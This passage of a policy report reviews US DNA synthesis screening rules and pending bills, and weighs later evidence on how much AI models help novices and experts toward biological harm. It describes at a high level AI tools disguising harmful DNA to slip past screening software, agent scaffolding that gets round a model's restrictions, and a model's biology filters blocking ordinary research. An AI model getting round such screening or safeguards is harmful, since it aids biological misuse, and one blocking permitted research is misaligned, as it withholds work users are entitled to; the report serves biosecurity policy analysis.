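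President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. His 5 May 2025 order on the safety and security of biological research directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a notice from ASPR, the federal health-preparedness agency. The order also called for enforcement mechanisms and a strategy for research that receives no federal money, according to a Washington Examiner commentary, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further in principle. NTI reported that it rejected voluntary screening as insufficient and called for enforcement.

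The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its terms. Anyone with federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers and run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, through a screener that NIST has tested. Benchtop machines may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Screeners report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers report concerns they cannot resolve. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

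Much of this resembles the cycle that commission staff proposed in June 2024, especially the independent testing and standard reporting rules. But NIST's duties depend on available funds. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, 王 (2026) relayed several US specialists' doubts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules cover only new benchtop machines. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back old machines, but do not have to.

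### The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act

The policy leaves out privately funded laboratories, and a later president could change it. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), or S. 3741, would cover those laboratories and make the policy harder for a later president to change. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January 2026.

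| | November 2026 policy | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and suppliers that want to sell to them | All companies selling synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States |
| Rules and tests | NIST writes standards and tests screeners | Commerce issues regulations within a year, with technical standards from NIST |
| Penalties | Loss of funding, and up to five years' ineligibility | Damages of up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for an organisation |
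| Review | At least every four years | At least every two years |

Under the bill, auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and a supplier that failed would have a grace period to fix the problem. Companies would share information, with privacy protections, to help detect suspicious orders split among several suppliers. According to 王, Kevin Esvelt of MIT saw the difficulty of detecting split orders as a weakness of the November policy. To limit the burden, the bill provides faster reviews for established institutions and exempts clearly harmless products from customer checks. It does not include the staff's reporting tiers.

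The commission staff worried in 2024 that US rules might drive customers and suppliers abroad. S. 3741 would apply based on the buyer's location, so a foreign company would have to comply to keep its American customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argued that such conditions on access to the US market could spread screening worldwide without a treaty. These conditions would not reach suppliers that sell only in other countries.

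Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026) wrote for the Federation of American Scientists, in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, that the commission's Recommendation 4.4A had partly inspired the bill. Senator Tom Cotton's office listed the commission among the bill's supporters, along with DNA suppliers such as Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026) welcomed the bill, and the commission reported in August that Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs had endorsed it.

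But the bill would not create the body the commissioners wanted. It would give OSTP 90 days to review federal biosecurity powers and plan improvements, then report on whether a new body is necessary. NIST would run a "sandbox" for testing security tools and forms of governance.

The bill was still pending in November 2026. A second bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee the same day, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would probably have to reintroduce the legislation.

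A voluntary alternative, H.R. 3029, has advanced further. It would have NIST support standards that companies could choose to follow. The House Science Committee's *The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* presents this as biosecurity "without regulation". The bill moved from the House to the Senate on 21 July 2026, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025). Seven weeks earlier, researchers, security experts and former White House officials had called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

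### Who has to test the AI models

Neither S. 3741 nor the November policy requires AI developers to test their models. A July 2026 policy bars federal funding for what the government calls "dangerous gain-of-function" research (Baer, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) adds that the policy applies when researchers plan to make a dangerous agent that they designed on a computer. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including building design tools, unless a country or other entity of concern takes part.

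Federal controls therefore apply mostly when a design is turned into physical material, although Hopkins and colleagues had asked for earlier checks. Congress has not passed a general law regulating AI, and developers assess biological risks under their own frameworks. One of them, Anthropic, proposed in June 2026 that governments require leading developers to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to an agency. The four organisations had asked the commission to recommend similar requirements two years earlier.

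## What later evidence says about the papers' risk judgments

No federal rule requires testing AI models for biological risk, so the evidence comes from independent researchers and from developers who test their own products. There is far more of it now than when NSCEB staff wrote their risk paper in January 2024, enough to check four of their judgments: that chatbots added little to what was on the internet, that design tools were out of amateurs' reach, that AI-designed DNA probably could not yet get past screening, and that nobody had shown a risky digital design to work in a living system. The judgment about screening became outdated first, while the others have held up in part.

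### Whether chatbots add anything to the internet

NSCEB staff supported their claim about chatbots with an article in *Foreign Policy* and a new study from RAND, a research organisation. For the RAND study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had 15 groups of three people plan a biological attack, some with the internet alone and some with an LLM as well. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk". The difference between the two sets of plans could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.64), according to a table of such studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

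Fifteen groups are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Walsh (2024) warned in March that neither this study nor another from the same period was conclusive. But the staff's view was still common. In August, Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reported that experts from OpenAI and RAND, among others, did not think current LLMs raised the risk. A December review by Anwar, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found the research too immature to support firm conclusions about either chatbots or biological tools.

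Two later trials compared novices who had LLMs from 2025 with novices who had only the internet. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 people worked on biology problems at a computer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), 153 people, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory for eight weeks.

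| Task | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| All computer tasks, accuracy | About 5% | Over 17% |
| Virology Capabilities Test, one of those tasks | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Growing human cells in the laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of expert-level questions, many of them about practical problems. Human experts averaged 22.1%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, so the novices with chatbots did slightly better than the average expert. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% by itself in September 2026, on a slightly updated version of the test. These results weaken the staff's argument that a chatbot offers nothing beyond the internet, because the novices in the comparison group had the internet and mostly failed to find the answers there.

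The laboratory results are much closer to what staff expected. Hong and colleagues set tasks that together represent making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus from gene therapy as a stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The LLM developers' safety filters were off. Four of the 77 participants with LLMs completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

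This result does not show that LLMs were useless. The group with LLMs was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial was also too small for such hard tasks. Its organisers had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but at the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

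The low success rate has two possible explanations. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing and watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, which fits this explanation and the staff's claim that an LLM cannot provide hands-on training. The other explanation is that the chatbots gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a study for RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, re-examined the transcripts and notebooks from one task, in which participants had to choose DNA components before assembling them.

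In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people with LLMs who requested materials were counted as having asked for the right ones. Many of them had requested several components and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a combination and a technique that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. So 31 people went wrong in planning and 17 in the lab work. Some of the 31 might have failed at the lab work anyway, but a better model would at least have got them that far. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes identified in their analysis.

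Their SecureBio colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. The trial gives this some support, because more than half of the novices learned to grow cells without any AI. But hardly anyone in either group finished the whole sequence.

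### Why the measurements disagree

Test scores, written plans and laboratory results measure different things. A person answering a test question is given the problem, while a novice writing a plan must work out which questions to ask. Graders judge the plan on paper and may miss a wrong quantity. In the laboratory, the same error ruins the experiment, and the novice has to work out why. Even the laboratory trial did not include obtaining the materials or setting up the facility. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, examines how far all such measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk.

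Planning trials have shown larger effects as the models have improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* lists a 2024 Anthropic trial with Claude 3 that found no significant benefit. It also lists a 2025 Anthropic trial in which participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. A laboratory trial that Anthropic ran in 2025 found no evidence of a benefit, but it had only eight participants.

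The staff's claim compared AI with the internet alone, so only a trial with that baseline can test it. In November 2026 the developer Reflection used a different baseline when it tested whether its Beam model helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus more than Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the trial was too small for statistical significance and could not show whether the plans would work in practice. Comparing a new model with an existing one is reasonable when deciding whether to release it, but if every developer did so, each could correctly report a small added risk while the total risk kept growing.

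### What the developers decided

AI companies are preparing for biological risks without waiting for laboratory proof. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected its coming models to reach the high-risk level for biology in its own safety framework. Anthropic applies a lower threshold to models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons, and a higher one to models that could replace the few world-class specialists needed to develop a new weapon.

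In September 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 as past the lower threshold, though it said it could not be fully confident, and judged that the model fell short of the higher one. Judging whether a model falls short of the higher threshold has become more difficult. In June 2026, Anthropic called this judgment "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models and thought that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. In November, it still did not consider the higher threshold crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's finding that no research plan from its expert exercises had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. He agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it.

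Anthropic therefore releases each of these models in two forms. The public version, Fable, blocks sensitive biology, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser limits. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic reduced the blocks on Fable 5 by about 85% in August 2026 because they were stopping too much ordinary, harmless research. Anthropic continued to block work with both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

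These decisions are precautions taken under uncertainty, so they are weak evidence that a novice could now make a weapon. They do show that at least two of the companies that know the models in most detail are no longer persuaded by the staff's reassurance. Opinion outside those companies is divided. MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日*, a Japanese edition of an article on AI-enabled weapons, notes that quite a few scientists consider existing measures sufficient.

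Staff may have worried too little about experts. Their table recorded no current concern about an expert with a chatbot. Biologists who tested Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. In the same month, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*). Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, counts five cases. Research that could support a weapon may have an innocent purpose, so the cases do not establish that anyone was building one. But the users were trained scientists, whereas most trials have concentrated on amateurs.

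A larger version of the laboratory trial, using 2026 models and novices who know how to use them, would do the most to resolve the disagreement over amateurs. If novices with AI still failed about as often as novices without it, the staff's point about hands-on skill would look much stronger. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Amateurs and design tools

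Commission staff thought biological design tools were too difficult for amateurs to use. In January 2024 they wrote that a chatbot that could operate these tools for its user was "still far from a reality".

That description of the software is out of date. An AI agent is a model that can run other programs and use their output to select the next step. A user can state a goal in plain language and leave the agent to choose a tool, set it up and interpret the results, steps that used to require an expert. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a biology system that appeared after their trial and makes fewer errors in analysing sequences and writing laboratory instructions. They caution against applying their results to such systems.

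General-purpose models have also become better at design work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Mythos 5.1 led on most of the company's life-science tests, including protein design. The company now compares its models' performance on an RNA design task with that of 57 people from the top of the US job market in machine learning for biology. The software added around a model can weaken its safeguards as well as extend its abilities. The September 2026 review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites a study of AI agents for biology in which the surrounding system let users get help that the underlying model would have restricted.

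Anthropic provides some indirect evidence on whether an amateur would end up with a useful design. In one exercise, five teams had 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Each team paired an expert in using LLMs with a biologist, who was a plant disease specialist on two teams and a general microbiologist on the other three. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

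The generalists all had doctorates, however. In Anthropic's other exercises, the model made errors, including quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. Users who knew how to challenge it tended to catch its mistakes, while others carried them forward. AI has therefore narrowed the gap between specialists and other biologists more than it has been shown to help amateurs. The staff's conclusion about amateurs may still be right, but the difficulty of the software is no longer a good reason for it.

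A fair test would give novices an agent connected to design tools, ask them to design a harmless molecule with a specified function, and have a laboratory make and test it. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate the most advanced design tools, including non-commercial ones. Non-commercial tools matter because a company can vet its customers and filter their requests, but nobody controls how a free tool is used once people have downloaded it.

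### Designs that pass screening

In April 2024, NSCEB staff judged that designing DNA to bypass screening was "likely beyond the capabilities" of AI at the time, citing only their own introductory paper from January. By 2025, researchers had shown that AI tools could disguise some harmful sequences well enough for screening software to miss them.

Developers of screening software responded with patches. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that, in one such test, patched tools could catch most of the sequences that current AI can disguise. It also describes newer tools that do more than look for a resemblance to known pathogens, for instance by predicting what a piece of DNA does. Staff were right to recommend this approach in 2024, when they called for more data linking sequences to their functions, although they were wrong about the timing of the risk.

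It is unclear how long the patches will work. Transformer calls the long-term robustness of screening an open question, and CSIS expects methods based on lists of known threats to miss AI-generated agents over time. A patch also protects only the suppliers that install it. However, a sequence that passes screening may not work once made. Anthropic plans to drop a SecureBio test of screening evasion from its future assessments because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

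No single experiment can settle this, because the design tools and the screening software both keep changing. NIST must now test screeners, which could provide regular evidence if it includes AI-designed sequences and repeats the tests as the design tools improve. Laboratory checks on harmless proteins could then show how many of the missed designs still function.

### From digital designs to living systems

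The commission's staff had treated risky digital designs as a single category. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) was more precise, dividing the problem into three parts.

- **Simple molecules.** AI tools could already design proteins and other molecules, including toxins. Someone would still have to make and test them.
- **Changes to existing pathogens.** Models could offer some guidance, but could not accurately predict how a change would affect the severity or spread of a disease.
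- **Whole new viruses.** AI tools could not design one.

The difference comes from how many things have to work together. A toxin may only need to bind to one target, while a virus has to enter a cell, copy itself, avoid the immune system and reach another host, and its genes affect several of these at once. The committee also noted that small changes in a virus can have large effects as it evolves, so even very good models might not predict the outcome.

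A shortage of data also limits misuse. Scientists have shared more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but they have measured properties such as the ability to escape immunity for only a small fraction of them. The commission wanted to end this shortage for the sake of medicine, but doing so would also loosen the limit on misuse. This strengthens the critics' case for controlling access to a narrow class of pathogen data while opening up the rest.

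The third finding soon needed qualifying, because in September 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported the first working viruses with complete genomes designed by AI. Of roughly 300 designs, 16 produced viable viruses. These were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and not people. The team had started from a small, well-studied virus, and the developers of its models had excluded viruses that infect humans, animals or plants from the training data.

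The result shows that AI can design something that replicates, one of the developments the National Academies had said should be monitored. It does not contradict the committee's main conclusion, which concerned agents able to cause an epidemic. A human virus must replicate in a far more complicated host, and most of the bacteriophage designs failed even in bacteria, so laboratory testing was still necessary to find the few that worked.

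Researchers may never directly test the narrow version of the staff's claim, that nobody had publicly shown an AI-designed pathogen to be harmful to people, because doing so would require making the kind of pathogen that biosecurity rules exist to prevent. Harmless systems would provide more informative evidence. Researchers could see whether the share of working bacteriophage designs rises, whether the designs differ more from known viruses, and whether models can predict the results of experiments that laboratories have already done safely.
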